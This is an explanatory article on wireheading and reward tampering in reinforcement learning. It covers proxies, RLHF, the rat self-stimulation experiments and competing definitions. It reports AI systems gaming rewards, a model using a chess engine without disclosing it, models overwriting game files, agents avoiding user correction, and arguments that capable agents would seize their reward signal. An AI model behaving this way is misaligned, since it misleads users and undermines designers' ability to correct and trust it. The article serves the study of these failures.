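# Wireheading in reward-maximising AI: seizing the reward or bypassing the activity a user values

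## Reward, proxies and where the word wireheading comes from

In artificial intelligence, wireheading means raising a measure of success by manipulating the measure, or the feeling it stands for, instead of achieving what it measures. A program that plays a board game would be wireheading if it tampered with the sensor that counts its points to raise its score without playing better. The word comes from science fiction, which drew on experiments in the 1950s in which rats pressed a lever to send current into their own brains.

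The idea matters for AI because developers build many systems by adjusting them to raise a score. When the score stands for a user's satisfaction, it can rise in ways that leave the user worse off. The system may interfere with the score or produce the feeling of satisfaction directly. It may also do exactly what the score measures, but hand a finished result to someone who wanted to do the work herself.

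### Learning from a score

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a system learns from the consequences of its own behaviour. Researchers call the system the agent and its current situation the state. When the agent takes an action, the state changes and the agent receives a number called the reward. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state. Training gradually changes the policy to make actions that led to high reward more likely. It aims for a high total reward over a whole stretch of activity, so an action that brings no reward now can still be worth taking if it leads to reward later.

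*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) uses an imaginary office-cleaning robot to illustrate how machine learning systems can go wrong. The state is the layout of the office and any mess in it, and the actions are moving, sweeping and mopping. The reward might be a point for every minute in which the robot's camera shows no mess. The training procedure refers only to points, not to cleanliness, so if the robot can earn points by shutting off its camera, training will strengthen that behaviour just as it would strengthen sweeping. Training would also strengthen behaviour that exploits an error in the code that computes the reward. A designer would call the error a bug, but for the agent, as Amodei and colleagues put it, the error is "simply how the environment works".

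### Proxies and Goodhart's law

Designers would rather reward the clean office itself, but the robot has access only to what its sensors pick up. Amodei and colleagues note that, in theory, some reward defined on the agent's actions and observations is always equivalent to the true objective. But such a reward often depends on long and complicated histories, and is too hard to use in practice.

The other obstacle is time. Perhaps the designer wants to know how happy the user would be after spending a few hours inspecting the robot's work. Training requires thousands of attempts, and nobody can run that inspection for every one. So designers use a proxy, which is a measurable stand-in that is quicker to check, such as whether the user looks pleased on walking in or whether any dirt is visible on the floor.

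Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. Suppose a designer notices that a cleaning robot uses more bleach on days when it cleans more, and decides to reward it for using bleach. The robot can now earn its reward by pouring bleach down the drain. The designer's observation was correct, but it covered only robots that were cleaning. Once bleach use is rewarded, training can reinforce any behaviour that uses bleach, including behaviour no one had seen when the designer noticed the correlation.

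### How human ratings become a reward

For many tasks, such as giving a helpful answer or writing a good summary, nobody can write down even a decent proxy. But people can usually tell which of two answers is better, and developers use these judgements as a source of reward. This method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is part of how companies trained ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

It starts with a language model that can already produce passable answers. The model writes two or more answers to the same prompt, and people pick the one they prefer. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, *r*. They fit it so that the gap between two numbers predicts people's choices:

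probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If the two answers have equal scores, the formula gives each a 50% chance of winning the comparison. If A scores two points higher, A's chance rises to 88%. Only the difference between the scores matters, so the scores have no natural zero and no unit.

In the last stage, the reward model scores the language model's answers in place of people, and training shifts the language model towards answers that score well. The language model is now the agent. Its state is the prompt plus the text it has written so far, and its action is the next piece of text. Developers usually subtract from the score a penalty that grows as the language model drifts from its starting point, partly because the reward model learned from ordinary answers and its scores are less trustworthy on strange ones.

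In early work on this approach with Atari video games, people watched pairs of short clips and chose the one in which the agent seemed to be playing better. Agents trained on those choices sometimes outperformed agents trained on the game's own score, since a person's judgement can carry information that the score leaves out. But the learned reward is a proxy for a proxy, because the reward model predicts raters' choices, which are themselves a stand-in for what users want. An answer that only looks good to a hurried rater can therefore earn as much reward as a good answer.

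### Rats at the lever

In 1953 James Olds, a psychologist with little experience of physiology, arrived at McGill University in Montreal for postdoctoral research. Peter Milner, a graduate student there, showed him how to implant electrodes in rats. Olds aimed his first one at the reticular formation, a part of the brainstem involved in sleep and arousal, but it ended up well forward of its target, as Norgren recounts in *James Olds and Pleasure in the Brain* (2015).

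Olds gave the rat a brief current whenever it went to one corner of a large box, and it kept returning to that corner. By rewarding each step in the right direction with a small shock, he could steer it almost anywhere. *James Olds* (Thompson, 1999) reprints his own description of a later test, in which the rat had gone 24 hours without food. Olds put it in a T-shaped runway with mash in both arms and current available halfway down the right arm. The rat learned to go to the halfway point and always stopped there without going on to the food.

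In the experiment that made the discovery famous, Olds and Milner's *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions* (1954), the rat controlled the current with a lever. For three hours, pressing the lever sent a pulse to the electrode, and for another half hour it did nothing. According to NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954*, the experimenters divided the session into 30-second intervals and counted the share in which the rat pressed at least once. They classed a site as rewarding if the rat pressed more with the current on than with it off. At other sites the rats did whatever they could to avoid the current, and at many it made no difference.

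Olds went on to map the brain this way, and in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (1958) he reported rates from about 200 lever presses an hour at some forebrain sites to 7,000 at one midbrain site. Well-fed rats crossed a grid that shocked their feet to reach the lever, and they tolerated stronger shocks than rats that had gone a day without food would accept to reach a meal.

Olds's 1958 article does not describe rats pressing until they starved to death, a detail that popular retellings add. In its most striking record, from a 48-hour session, one rat pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, fell asleep, and resumed at the same rate when it woke. Not every electrode produced such sustained pressing. One rat with an electrode in the forebrain pressed about 1,000 times a day, whether it had one hour or the whole day to do so.

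The story of rats starving for brain stimulation has a basis in a 1965 experiment by Routtenberg and Lindy, which Shizgal cites in the review *Brain Stimulation Reward*. The only food was in the chamber where strong stimulation was also available, and the rats worked for the current instead of eating, and starved. A more recent paper, *Feasibility and Safety of Continuous and Chronic Bilateral Deep Brain Stimulation*, claims to refute the idea. Its rats received continuous stimulation of the same pathway for up to six weeks, lost some weight at first, then stabilised and began to gain. This refutes less than the paper claims, because the experimenters delivered the current and the rats never had to choose between a lever and a meal. The result does show that stimulation by itself need not destroy the appetite. The 1965 rats starved because they chose stimulation when working the lever took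 time away from their only food.

Researchers still disagree about whether the rats enjoyed the stimulation. Olds wrote of "pleasure centers". Many later researchers separate "wanting", the pull towards a reward, from "liking", the pleasure of having it. *Endogenous opioids in the olfactory tubercle and their roles in olfaction*, a recent review, describes lever pressing as evidence of wanting and not necessarily of pleasure. Shizgal notes that others contest this reading, and also presents an account from machine learning. In temporal-difference learning, a reinforcement learning method, the agent keeps predicting future reward and corrects its predictions using the gap between what it predicted and what arrived. In the 1990s Montague, Dayan and Sejnowski noticed that the firing of certain dopamine neurons in monkeys closely resembles that gap. On their proposal, the electrode produces a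 false signal that things have gone better than expected, and the brain raises its estimate of the value of whatever the animal just did. Shizgal calls the rat "the victim of a hallucination of value". The original version of the theory has trouble explaining why experienced rats still prefer stronger currents to weaker ones, since the estimated values of both should eventually reach the same ceiling. Still, it describes, without reference to pleasure, how a learner can come to pursue a signal that is no longer connected to anything useful.

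### People with electrodes

Doctors soon gave people the same kind of control. In 1963 a group under Robert Heath at Tulane University published an experiment on a 35-year-old man with electrodes in eight brain structures. *When "altering brain function" becomes "mind control"* recounts that the man had a lever and a button, and that the researchers kept changing which electrode each one controlled. Patients could also explain why they stimulated their brains. *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man*, a report on two patients, found that they would stimulate some sites at a high rate for reasons other than pleasure.

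The case closest to the popular image of wireheading is a 48-year-old woman with an electrode in her thalamus, deep in the brain. *Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation*, by Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues, reported that she came to stimulate herself compulsively, with erotic sensations. Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008) quotes further details from the case report. At the worst she used the device all day, neglected her hygiene and her family, and developed a chronic sore on the finger she used to turn the dial. She tampered with the device to get a stronger current, and at times she begged for someone to limit her access to it, then demanded it back. Her case shows that a person can recognise that seeking the signal is harmful and still seek it, though one patient cannot show how common this is.

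### From fiction to AI

Larry Niven, an American science fiction writer, coined the word in his 1969 novella *Death by Ecstasy*. A wirehead in Niven's stories is a person with an implant called a droud, which feeds current to the brain's pleasure centre. Most wireheads die because they stop looking after themselves. Niven explains the habit using a version of the rat experiments in which the animals press a lever until they die. He also invented the tasp, a device that stimulates someone else's pleasure centre from a distance, without surgery. In the stories, using a tasp on someone without their consent counts as a violation.

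By 2016 the word "wireheading" was common enough in AI research that Amodei and colleagues could cite five earlier works for it. They explained that in any real machine some sensor or circuit has to compute the reward, which textbooks treat as supplied by the environment. An agent that can act broadly enough can also act on that circuit and give itself a high reward "by fiat". They considered this failure especially difficult to prevent, and especially worrying when a person is part of the circuit, because the agent then has an incentive to coerce or harm that person.

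The analogy with the rats holds in that a learner gains control of the signal that steers its learning. It is looser when it comes to feeling, because the reward in an AI system is a number, and the argument does not require the system to feel anything when that number goes up. The user's feelings matter if the reward depends on how satisfied a person feels, since the system can then raise its reward by manipulating those feelings. That case is closer to the tasp than to the droud.

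### The evening crossword

Suppose a woman does a crossword every evening because she enjoys it. The designers of her AI assistant want it to make her evenings better. They can't measure that directly, so they use a proxy and reward the assistant when the record shows that evening's puzzle as finished. This is a reasonable proxy, because she has generally had a good time on the evenings when she finishes the puzzle.

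The assistant has three ways to earn the reward. It can give her hints when she asks for them, so that she solves the puzzle herself. It can fill in the whole grid as soon as the puzzle appears. Or it can leave the grid blank and alter the record to show the puzzle as finished. All three earn the same reward, but giving hints is the least reliable, since she may get stuck or go to bed.

Altering the record is wireheading, because it raises the measure when no puzzle has been finished. Filling in the grid is an activity shortcut, which delivers the end result of an activity but removes the activity the user valued. Better security around the record would prevent the false entry but not the shortcut, because the record is accurate when the grid is filled, even though the woman has lost her evening of solving the crossword.

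## What counts as wireheading

In the crossword example, altering the record was wireheading and filling in the grid was not. Researchers draw that boundary in different places, and each of their definitions leaves some cases unresolved. Some definitions depend on what the system acts on, and others on what its designers wanted. Researchers also disagree about which failures the word should cover.

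### A weather machine and its barometers

Stuart Armstrong's *Defining AI wireheading* (2019) works from examples towards a definition. Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, imagines an AI that controls the weather and receives a reward for raising air pressure. It could get that reward in at least six ways:

- rewrite the internal counter that stores the reward
- change the signal on the wire that feeds the counter
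- threaten the people who decide what to put on the wire
- take over the world's barometers and set them to show record pressure
- build a small dome around each barometer and pump in air
- fill the atmosphere with carbon dioxide, so that the pressure really does rise

Armstrong counts all of these as wireheading except filling the atmosphere with carbon dioxide. That would be a disastrous way to follow the instruction, since the designers presumably wanted better weather for people to enjoy, but the AI would change the atmosphere itself, on the same scale as its goal.

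Under the definition Armstrong draws from these cases, an agent wireheads if, instead of moving towards a goal, it manipulates a narrow channel meant to measure that goal, and the channel then fails to measure it. "Narrow" means much smaller than the thing it measures. The channel could be a memory cell, a wire, the testimony of frightened people or a few cubic metres of air. This definition can apply to a system without a diagram of it, whereas others, including some of Armstrong's own, start from a diagram of one particular system and specify in advance which part the agent must not touch.

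The domes are the most instructive case because they show that a measurement can fail even when every instrument is accurate. Each barometer correctly measures the pressure of the air around it, but that pressure no longer indicates anything about the rest of the atmosphere. In the carbon dioxide case, the barometers still track the atmosphere, but if the goal was better weather, high pressure is no longer a sign of it. The main reason not to call this wireheading is that the atmosphere is not a narrow channel.

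Narrowness comes in degrees. Armstrong says that if the domes grew until they merged into a single dome around the planet, pumping air into it would not be wireheading. He accepts that for some domes of intermediate size, the question must have no clear answer. A commenter on the post objected that an AI with a reasonably simple goal would build either the small domes or the big one, not medium-sized ones. That may be a fair prediction about simple goals, but it doesn't make the definition more precise, and a reward that designers have patched several times need not be simple.

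Whether an AI is wireheading also depends on what people want from it, so nobody can tell by inspecting the program alone. Armstrong gives the example of an AI competing against another for the highest score in a game, built by makers who do not care how it gets the score. Taking control of the score would then be success, because the score is the goal. The same behaviour from the same program would be wireheading if its makers had wanted it to play well.

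### Teaching to the test, and a boat that never finishes

Armstrong notes that every case of wireheading is a case of Goodhart's law, since the agent is maximising a proxy. Not every case of Goodhart's law is wireheading, however, as teaching to the test shows. A school that cares only about exam results drills its students in particular skills and has them memorise particular facts, which may make the results a poorer guide to how well educated the students are. But teachers use drilling and memorisation anyway, and the students do learn what the exam covers. Except in extreme cases, Armstrong does not think the school has taken control of a narrow channel, which it would have done by changing the marks.

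The boat in CoastRunners, a racing video game, is harder to classify. Most players try to finish the race quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress round the course. *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (2016) describes an agent that OpenAI trained on the score, on the assumption that a high score would go with finishing the race. Instead, the agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and hit the same targets each time they reappeared. Broadview Press' *Case Study* (2025) adds that the boat crashed, caught fire and went the wrong way, and still scored about 20% higher than human players.

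Armstrong thinks an agent that goes round in circles to hit targets in a game is probably not wireheading. The world of the game is small, and the designers did want the agent to hit targets, though it found an unusual way to do so. Armstrong would be more inclined to call it wireheading if the same thing happened inside a much richer game such as SimCity. There, the player builds a city and the score is meant to reflect its population, finances and amenities, so going round in circles would be a tiny part of what the score should summarise. On this view, the same loophole looks more like wireheading when the system's job is broader.

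### Exploiting the score or changing it

Everitt and Hutter (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, draw a different distinction, between two ways an agent can get reward without doing the task. It can exploit a mistake in the process that computes the reward, which they call reward gaming and many others call specification gaming, or it can modify that process, which they call reward tampering. The boat's behaviour was reward gaming, because the points counter worked as the game's programmers had written it.

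An agent can tamper with the scoring rule, the inputs, or the feedback that updates the rule. It tampers with the scoring rule if it hacks the program that determines the reward. It tampers with the inputs if it glues a picture in front of its camera so that the task looks finished. A self-driving car also tampers with its inputs if it finds a bug in its GPS receiver, uses it to appear to be at the destination, and stops driving. When people's judgements keep updating the scoring rule, the agent might tamper with feedback by preventing the user from giving it, or by manipulating the user into giving feedback that raises its reward.

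Most of Armstrong's list fits this scheme. Threatening the people is feedback tampering, and the domes are input tampering. The carbon dioxide is gaming.

*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) treats wireheading as the kind of reward hacking in which the agent manipulates the measurement process. It argues that the remedies for wireheading and other reward hacking "differ fundamentally". Designers can deal with a flawed objective by writing a better one, while wireheading calls for a system that cannot control its own reward signal. A commenter on Armstrong's post doubted that the distinction was worthwhile, on the grounds that the remedy is always a reward that matches the real goal. The paper's position is stronger, because even a perfect scoring rule gives no protection against an agent that can replace it.

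The division is less clear for input tampering. An agent changes what its camera shows both when it turns its head and when it covers the lens with a picture. Everitt and Hutter call it tampering only when the agent pushes the relationship between the task and the image beyond the range the designers intended, so intentions matter here too. They also grant that input tampering is a kind of gaming, because the agent leaves the scoring rule unchanged and only feeds it false input.

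Skalse, Howe and colleagues go further in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) and call the distinction between tampering and gaming "somewhat imprecise". They argue that a reward function could in principle penalise every form of tampering, provided that the effects show up in the state it scores. Any tampering would then be evidence that the reward function was badly written, and exploiting a badly written reward function is gaming. But Everitt and Hutter note that the original reward function cannot penalise the agent once a new one has replaced it. The distinction therefore still holds, at least for tampering with the reward function itself.

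Feedback raises a harder problem because the agent may change a person's mind. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) imagine a system that directs traffic and earns reward by satisfying its users' preferences. It can give users useful directions or nudge them to prefer destinations that are easier to reach. Either way, the users get what they now want and the system gets a high reward. Krakovna and colleagues see no clear distinction between satisfying the preferences and influencing them.

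Skalse and colleagues' own definition avoids these disputes by ignoring how the agent gets its reward. They compare two reward functions, the proxy and the true one, over a set of possible policies. The pair is hackable if the set contains two policies, π and π′, such that

proxy(π) < proxy(π′) and true(π) > true(π′)

where each term is the total reward that the policy earns on average. In words, some change of behaviour raises the proxy and lowers what people actually want. Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, for an owner who values each clean room at 1. If the robot's reward covers only the attic, the pair is hackable: the proxy ranks cleaning the attic (1) above cleaning the other two rooms (0), while the owner ranks them 1 against 2. If the reward covers the attic and the bedroom, the pair is unhackable, even though the proxy still leaves out the kitchen.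 No choice of rooms that scores higher on the proxy is worse for the owner.

### One word, several meanings

Leo Gao's *Clarifying wireheading terminology* reserves "wireheading" for cases where the agent tampers directly with the reward signal going into the learning algorithm, for example by setting the memory register that holds the reward. Gao's human equivalent is taking a dopamine agonist, a drug that acts on the brain's dopamine receptors. Changing the function that computes the reward is a separate category, with meditation as the human example. Feeding that function false inputs is another, with virtual reality as the human example. Gao classes everything else as specification gaming or reward hacking, and uses the two terms interchangeably.

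On this usage, only the counter and the wire in Armstrong's list are wireheading, and the domes are input tampering. Gao still says that all three kinds of tampering amount to "not caring about the real world" in some way, whereas specification gaming is "caring about the real world in the wrong way". Armstrong leaves out the carbon dioxide for a similar reason.

In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) uses the word more widely. The delusion box is an imaginary device, proposed by Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau in 2011, that lets an agent control its own observations. This would seem to be input tampering in Gao's scheme, but Hibbard calls it a precise analogy to Olds and Milner's experiment because both the rat and the agent act to increase their own reward. Gao's usage fits the anatomy of that experiment better, since the electrode bypassed the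 rat's senses instead of showing it imaginary food. But in Ring and Orseau's model, a reinforcement learning agent receives its reward as part of what it observes, so a box that controls the observations also controls the reward signal, and the two usages differ little.

The umbrella terms are just as unsettled. Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind use "specification gaming" for the whole family. It includes a simulated robot arm that was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one but flipped the red block over instead, because its reward depended on the height of the block's bottom face. It also includes an advanced AI that hijacks its computer and sets its own reward, which Everitt and Hutter would call tampering. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) also treats reward hacking and specification gaming as the same thing. It divides the family by whether the flaw lies in the reward or in the learning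 environment, and calls the boundary "necessarily fuzzy" because the two together specify the task.

Other papers use "specification gaming" and "reward hacking" differently. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses "reward hacking" for what models learn to do in training and "specification gaming" for what they do once people are using them. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) uses "specification gaming" both as another name for reward hacking and as one of its six categories, which also include reward tampering and wireheading. Readers therefore can't tell from the term "specification gaming" alone whether a system found a loophole or rewrote its own score. Using the term only for loopholes that leave the reward process intact at least makes that clear.

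### A chess game with an ambiguous instruction

Even with agreed terms, it can be hard to tell whether a system did something its users didn't intend, because the users may not have said what they intended. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined* (November 2026), Hoang tested how much depends on the wording. The experiment repeated an earlier one in which OpenAI's Astra model plays a single game of chess against a strong program. According to the prompt, the model was "being evaluated on your ability to play chess" and only a win would score. The model could access a chess engine, Stockfish, from its environment.

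Astra used the engine in all 20 games, winning 19 and drawing one, but never disclosed this in its final output. Hoang then changed the phrase to "your own ability" and linked it to a short file that defined it as the capacity to perform a task through one's own knowledge, understanding and reasoning. The file did not mention engines or forbid any tool. Over five games, Astra read the file at the start of each, never used the engine, and lost every game.

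Hoang then tried 41 versions of the prompt to find the smallest change that worked, and ran the five most promising ones ten times each. Replacing "your ability" with "your own reasoning", with no linked file, reduced engine use to one game in ten. Three other versions that linked to a few words about reasoning reduced it to zero. A file that said only "Your own knowledge." left it at three in ten.

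Hoang argues that a model trained to use tools could plausibly read "your ability" as including the tools available to it, and that failing to infer an unstated rule is different from knowingly breaking one. Brendan Long objected in a comment that this does little to reassure users. An experimenter can try every phrasing and see which one works, but someone with a practical task needs to know beforehand that the AI will do what they meant. The objection is sound, and compatible with Hoang's point. The 20 games are weak evidence that Astra knowingly cheated, but good evidence that people should not rely on it to fill in an unstated rule. The experiment also doesn't show why the new wording worked. It may have made the task clearer or suggested what a grader would object to.

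However Astra interpreted the instruction, it did not tamper with the results, because the 19 wins and the draw were played out on the board. In an earlier test by Palisade Research, a group that studies risks from AI, researchers told several models to try to win against Stockfish. Fortune (2025) reported that some used Stockfish to choose their moves, while others overwrote the game's files. Only overwriting the files makes the record of the game inaccurate, but Fortune's report called both cheating. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) criticises the Palisade study for questionable prompting and an imprecise definition of the behaviour, but still considers the evidence enough for a verdict of "weakly plausible".

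Using the engine is partly like filling in the crossword, because the testers wanted to see the model think and had no use for a win without the thinking. But unlike the crossword assistant, which takes over the user's activity, the model skipped its own.

### Whose satisfaction, and what gets bypassed

Two questions sort these cases better than the word "wireheading" does. One is whose satisfaction goes up. It may be only the machine's, which here just means that its reward rises, or a person may feel more satisfied as well. The other question is what the system bypasses. It can bypass the measurement, so that a high score no longer depends on achieving anything. Or it can bypass the activity, so that the result is real but the person had no part in producing it. The crossword assistant could fail in all four ways:

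| | Only the machine's reward rises | The person feels satisfied too |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Bypasses the measurement** | It alters the record and leaves the grid blank. | Its reward is her reported satisfaction, and it stimulates her brain to produce the feeling. |
| **Bypasses the activity** | It fills in the grid, and she is annoyed. | It fills in the grid, and she is pleased to see it finished. |

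The CoastRunners boat and the carbon dioxide cases are ordinary specification gaming, so they belong in neither row. The points counter and the barometers kept working, and nobody lost an activity they had wanted to take part in.

Filling in the grid is mostly not wireheading by Armstrong's definition, because the record shows the puzzle as finished, and it is. A dome around a barometer cuts it off from the atmosphere it was there to measure, whereas the record still tracks the puzzle. Filling in the grid instead breaks the designers' assumption that a finished puzzle means an enjoyable evening, much as the carbon dioxide breaks the assumption that high pressure means good weather. The argument for calling it wireheading is that the designers wanted the woman to have a good evening, the grid is a very small part of that, and a finished grid stops being a sign of a good evening once the assistant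 fills it in. This argument gets stronger as the goal gets broader, as it did with SimCity. If the assistant's job were to look after the woman's whole life, and finished puzzles were its only measure of success, filling in grids would look a lot like wireheading.

Under Everitt and Hutter's definition, the filled grid is gaming because the assistant leaves the reward process alone. It is also gaming in Gao's terms, under which even the altered record is not wireheading, since the assistant changes an input and not the reward signal itself. *Wireheading*, an online reference entry, extends the word to any method that produces "counterfeit utility by directly maximizing a good feeling" without achieving what people value. This wider definition clearly covers stimulating the woman's brain. It might cover the filled grid if the assistant did it to give her the pleasant feeling of having finished,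 but not if she is annoyed.

Skalse and colleagues' definition covers both the false entry and the filled grid but does not distinguish between them. Suppose that with hints the woman finishes the puzzle on 80% of evenings, and that she enjoys solving it whether or not she finishes. The observed reward for giving hints then averages 0.8. If the intended reward is 1 for an evening of solving and 0 otherwise, hints earn an intended reward of 1. Filling in the grid raises the observed reward to 1 and lowers the intended reward to 0, and so does altering the record.

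These verdicts assume that she wanted to solve the puzzle herself. If she needed a completed grid for a competition that closes in ten minutes, filling it in for her would be the help she wanted. An assistant that knows only that she wants the crossword finished is in much the same position as Astra with "your ability".

People discuss the two failures together because both arise when the assistant's reward doesn't fully capture what the woman wants. Fixing one can make the other possible. Suppose the designers rule out the shortcut by rewarding only letters she types herself. The reward now depends on a log of who typed each letter, so an assistant that can edit the log can fill in the grid under her name.

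## The argument that a reward maximiser will take control of its reward

The crossword assistant can alter the record, but it can also give hints. Some researchers argue that a sufficiently capable reward maximiser would tamper with its reward in almost any setting that allowed it, even if it could do the task well. Their argument has four premises:

1. The agent chooses actions by how much observed reward it expects from them.
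2. Some of its available actions change the reward process.
3. The agent can find those actions and predict their effect on its reward.
4. After costs and risks, tampering brings more observed reward than doing the task.

An agent that meets all four conditions will tamper with its reward. It need not be hostile or misunderstand its task. It may correctly predict that its designers would object, but their objection gives it a reason not to tamper only if the objection would reduce its reward.

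### Two ways to raise a score

Everitt and Hutter, with their co-authors Ramana Kumar and Victoria Krakovna, express the problem as a mathematical model. At step t the world is in a state, S_t. The scoring rule, R, has adjustable settings, Θ. The rule actually running at step t has the settings Θ_t, and the rule the designers intended has the settings Θ*. The same state can therefore receive two different scores:

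observed reward at step t = R(S_t; Θ_t)

intended reward at step t = R(S_t; Θ*)

A standard reinforcement learning agent maximises the expected sum of its observed rewards. In the textbook model, its actions affect only the state. In the model considered here, its actions and any corrections from the user also affect the next settings of the reward function. The agent can therefore raise its observed reward either by improving the state or by changing the settings used to score it. The user generally benefits only from a better state.

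Everitt and Hutter say that an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event would increase its observed reward. They conclude that a standard agent "may" have an instrumental goal to tamper with its reward function. They say "may" because their method traces which parts of a system can influence which others. It can show that an action could affect the reward through the settings, but not that any such action would raise it. They give an exception: if the running rule already assigns the maximum reward to every state, tampering cannot increase it. The model makes the second premise precise, but whether tampering would increase the reward depends on the case.

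### Rocks and diamonds

Everitt and Hutter illustrate the model with a small grid containing one diamond, two rocks and a goal area. The agent pushes objects by walking into them. Its designers want the diamond in the goal area and the rocks kept out. At each step the agent receives

observed reward = Θ_diamond × (diamonds in the goal area) + Θ_rock × (rocks in the goal area)

The intended settings are +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks, but the program starts with them reversed. A user stands on one tile of the grid and corrects both settings when the agent walks over that tile. Each setting also has its own tile, and when the agent steps on it, that setting switches between −1 and +1.

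The agent has three main options. The rewards below are for each step after it has finished moving the objects:

| What the agent does | Diamond setting | Rock setting | Observed reward | Intended reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Visits the user, then delivers only the diamond | +1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Avoids the user and delivers only the rocks | −1 | +1 | 2 | −2 |
| Switches the diamond setting and delivers everything | +1 | +1 | 3 | −1 |

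An optimal standard agent sets both parameters to +1 and collects everything. It then observes three times the reward it would get for doing the intended task, while the intended reward falls from 1 to 1 − 2 = −1. Even an agent that never changes either parameter has reason to tamper with feedback by staying away from the user, because being corrected would reduce its reward.

Tampering takes time, so whether it earns more reward than doing the task depends on how long the agent has. Suppose delivering the diamond properly takes 10 steps, and switching the setting and delivering everything takes 30. If we ignore any reward along the way, an agent with N steps in total earns N − 10 by doing the task and 3 × (N − 30) by tampering. Tampering earns more if N is greater than 40. The agent spends the extra steps only once and collects the higher reward at every later step, so a long horizon favours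 tampering.

Nothing in the grid marks the setting tiles as special. Everitt and Hutter point out that a standard description of the environment does not show whether an agent is tampering. Someone first has to specify which part of the world counts as the scoring rule. The agent can therefore end up with both settings at +1 without any concept of cheating, just by learning that walking over a certain tile leads to more reward.

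Real software can contain such tiles without its makers knowing. Some versions of Super Mario have a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making a particular sequence of moves. Everitt and Hutter suggest that a capable agent could use the bug to maximise its score directly. An agent restricted to ordinary game moves may therefore still be able to reach the reward process.

### The delusion box

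An agent can also falsify the inputs to the scoring rule without changing the rule itself. In another version of the grid, the agent sees only four nearby tiles, and its reward depends on how many diamonds it sees in the goal area. It can add fake diamonds to its view, and it gets the most reward by filling its view with fakes and then walking to the goal area.

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau use their delusion box to study this kind of tampering in general. Their agents are variants of AIXI, an idealised mathematical learning agent that no real computer could run. At first the box passes each observation to the agent unchanged. One part of each action affects the outside world, and the other is a program for the box. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so a reinforcement learning agent can program the box to replace every reward with 1.

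The agent may not be sure that the box exists. Let p be the probability it assigns to the box, and let r be the average reward it expects from the task if there is a box and it doesn't use it. Ring and Orseau compare the two choices on assumptions that favour the task:

- Using the box brings at least p × 1, even if the agent earns nothing when there is no box.
- Doing the task brings at most p × r + (1 − p) × 1, which assumes that the task earns the maximum when there is no box.

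The first quantity is larger than the second when

p > 1 / (2 − r)

If the agent expects an average reward of 0.5 from the task, it will use the box by the time it is two-thirds sure that the box exists. If it expects 0.9, the threshold is about 91%. It may switch earlier, since the assumptions favoured the task. If the task already earns 1 at every step, the threshold is 100%, and under the formula the agent has no reason to switch. This matches Everitt and Hutter's exception for an agent that already receives the maximum everywhere.

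Giving the agent a goal instead of a reward does not solve the problem if the agent judges success by its observations. Ring and Orseau argue that such an agent would program the box to show it the goal achieved. An agent rewarded for correct predictions would make the box produce something easy to predict. The exception is an agent that seeks knowledge about its environment, which has no lasting use for the box because the box can only return what the agent has put into it.

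These agents lose different amounts of information when they delude themselves. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace what they observe, so they can no longer see their real environment. The reinforcement learning agent replaces only the reward and still receives all its other information. Everitt and Hutter make a similar point. If the agent and the scoring rule share a camera, covering the lens deprives the agent of information it may need, but if the scoring rule has its own camera, the agent can cover that one and still see.

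*AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of this family of agents, includes a grid where an agent that steps on one special tile can replace all its rewards with the largest whole number that JavaScript handles safely, about 10^16. The accompanying text calls wireheading "almost by definition" the rational choice for a reward maximiser. That description fits this agent because its program explicitly selects actions by expected reward, but training may not produce agents that choose in the same way.

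### Why an agent would suspect that the reward is the goal

Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough to think the box likely. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) give a reason why a capable agent would look for something like it. When designers send a large reward, they mean that something about the world is satisfactory, and they leave the agent to work out what. The agent may conclude that the sending of the reward itself satisfied them, and no observation can refute that.

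For example, suppose the crossword assistant is unsure whether its reward comes from finished puzzles or from entries in the record. On an ordinary evening, both hypotheses predict the same reward. The assistant can test them by marking one blank puzzle as finished. It loses one evening's reward if the reward comes from finished puzzles, but if the reward comes from the record, it learns how to get the full reward every evening. The reward arrives, because the reward process has only ever had access to the record. If the designers notice the false entry and withhold the reward, the assistant can still conclude that reward comes from entries nobody questions.

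Cohen defends the paper's six assumptions in an essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*. They are, in plainer words:

- The agent is at least as good as a person at forming hypotheses about its environment.
- It weighs the costs and benefits of learning more, and acts rationally on the result.
- It has no strong built-in bias against the hypothesis that reward comes from the physical signal.
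- It can test that hypothesis cheaply.
- If no theoretical argument rules out taking control of the signal, an agent with enough possible actions can probably do it.
- A sufficiently advanced agent can beat a weaker one in any contest that it is possible to win.

The essay also describes agents for which some of these assumptions fail. An agent that has only seen chessboards would probably explain its reward by won games, because the alternative explanation, a memory cell in a computer on Earth, is far more complicated. Cohen expects this protection to weaken as developers give agents ready-made models of the real world. An agent that plans only a short way ahead may not find the test worthwhile, since even one lost reward is a large share of the total it considers. Cohen thinks developers will often want agents that plan further ahead. People could also confine the agent and its operator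 together until the task ends, but Cohen doubts that many developers would take the trouble.

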